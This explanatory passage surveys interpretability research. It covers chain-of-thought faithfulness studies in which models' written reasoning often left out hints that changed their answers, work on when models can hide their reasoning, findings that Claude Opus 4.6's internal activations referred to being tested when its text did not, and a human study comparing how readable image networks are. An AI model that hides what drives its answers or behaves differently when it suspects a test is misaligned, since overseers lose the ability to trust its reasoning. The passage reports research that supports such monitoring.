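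In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. An engineer who can check a hypothesis this way can tolerate some false details in an explanation, but a member of the public who wants the reasons for a decision can't.

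### A language model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues still classify it as a post-hoc explanation. Ordinary training does not ensure that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, and checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint when it changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer that left out the hint.

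In a second study from 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models, without hints, whether one thing was larger or later than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models said yes both times and gave reasons for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done badly on the test with hints. The second test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, so it misses a model that is consistently influenced by something it never mentions.

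A model can follow a hint without writing out any steps, so its chain of thought can easily omit the hint. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models are much less able to hide their reasoning when a task is too difficult to do without writing out the steps. A chain of thought may therefore be a better guide to how a model solved a hard problem than to why it preferred one applicant over another.

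In Anthropic's 2026 checks on Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the translated activations referred to being tested but the model's own text did not. These references were more common in real tests than in ordinary use, and they became rarer when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. One would expect this pattern if the translations were right. But nobody can directly observe whether the model represents a conversation as a test, so the translations can only be checked against other post-hoc explanations.

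### Are more capable models harder to read?

If networks became easier to interpret as they improved, researchers would not have to design them to be interpretable. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six image networks. Two had learned from labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models, which learn from huge collections without such labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks.

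The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract features from each network. They showed people examples of what activated a feature, then asked them either to click where the feature would appear in a new picture or to describe it in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. A click score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions were, and confidence is out of 5.

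| Network | Training | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, which they understood worst, so asking them how clear the features seemed would have given the wrong answer.

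Colin and colleagues present DINOv3 as an encouraging exception because it is among the most capable of the six networks and also one of the more interpretable foundation models. Its training encourages features that respond to a small area of the picture, and such features were easier to understand across the six networks. But the exception is modest, since DINOv3 still scored well below ViT-B and no better than CLIP on clicks.

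They also conclude that readability is unrelated to ability, because none of the correlations between them was statistically significant. With only six networks, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. The correlations between readability and accuracy at classifying images and outlining objects were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a trade-off is still possible. In these networks, greater ability did not come with greater readability.
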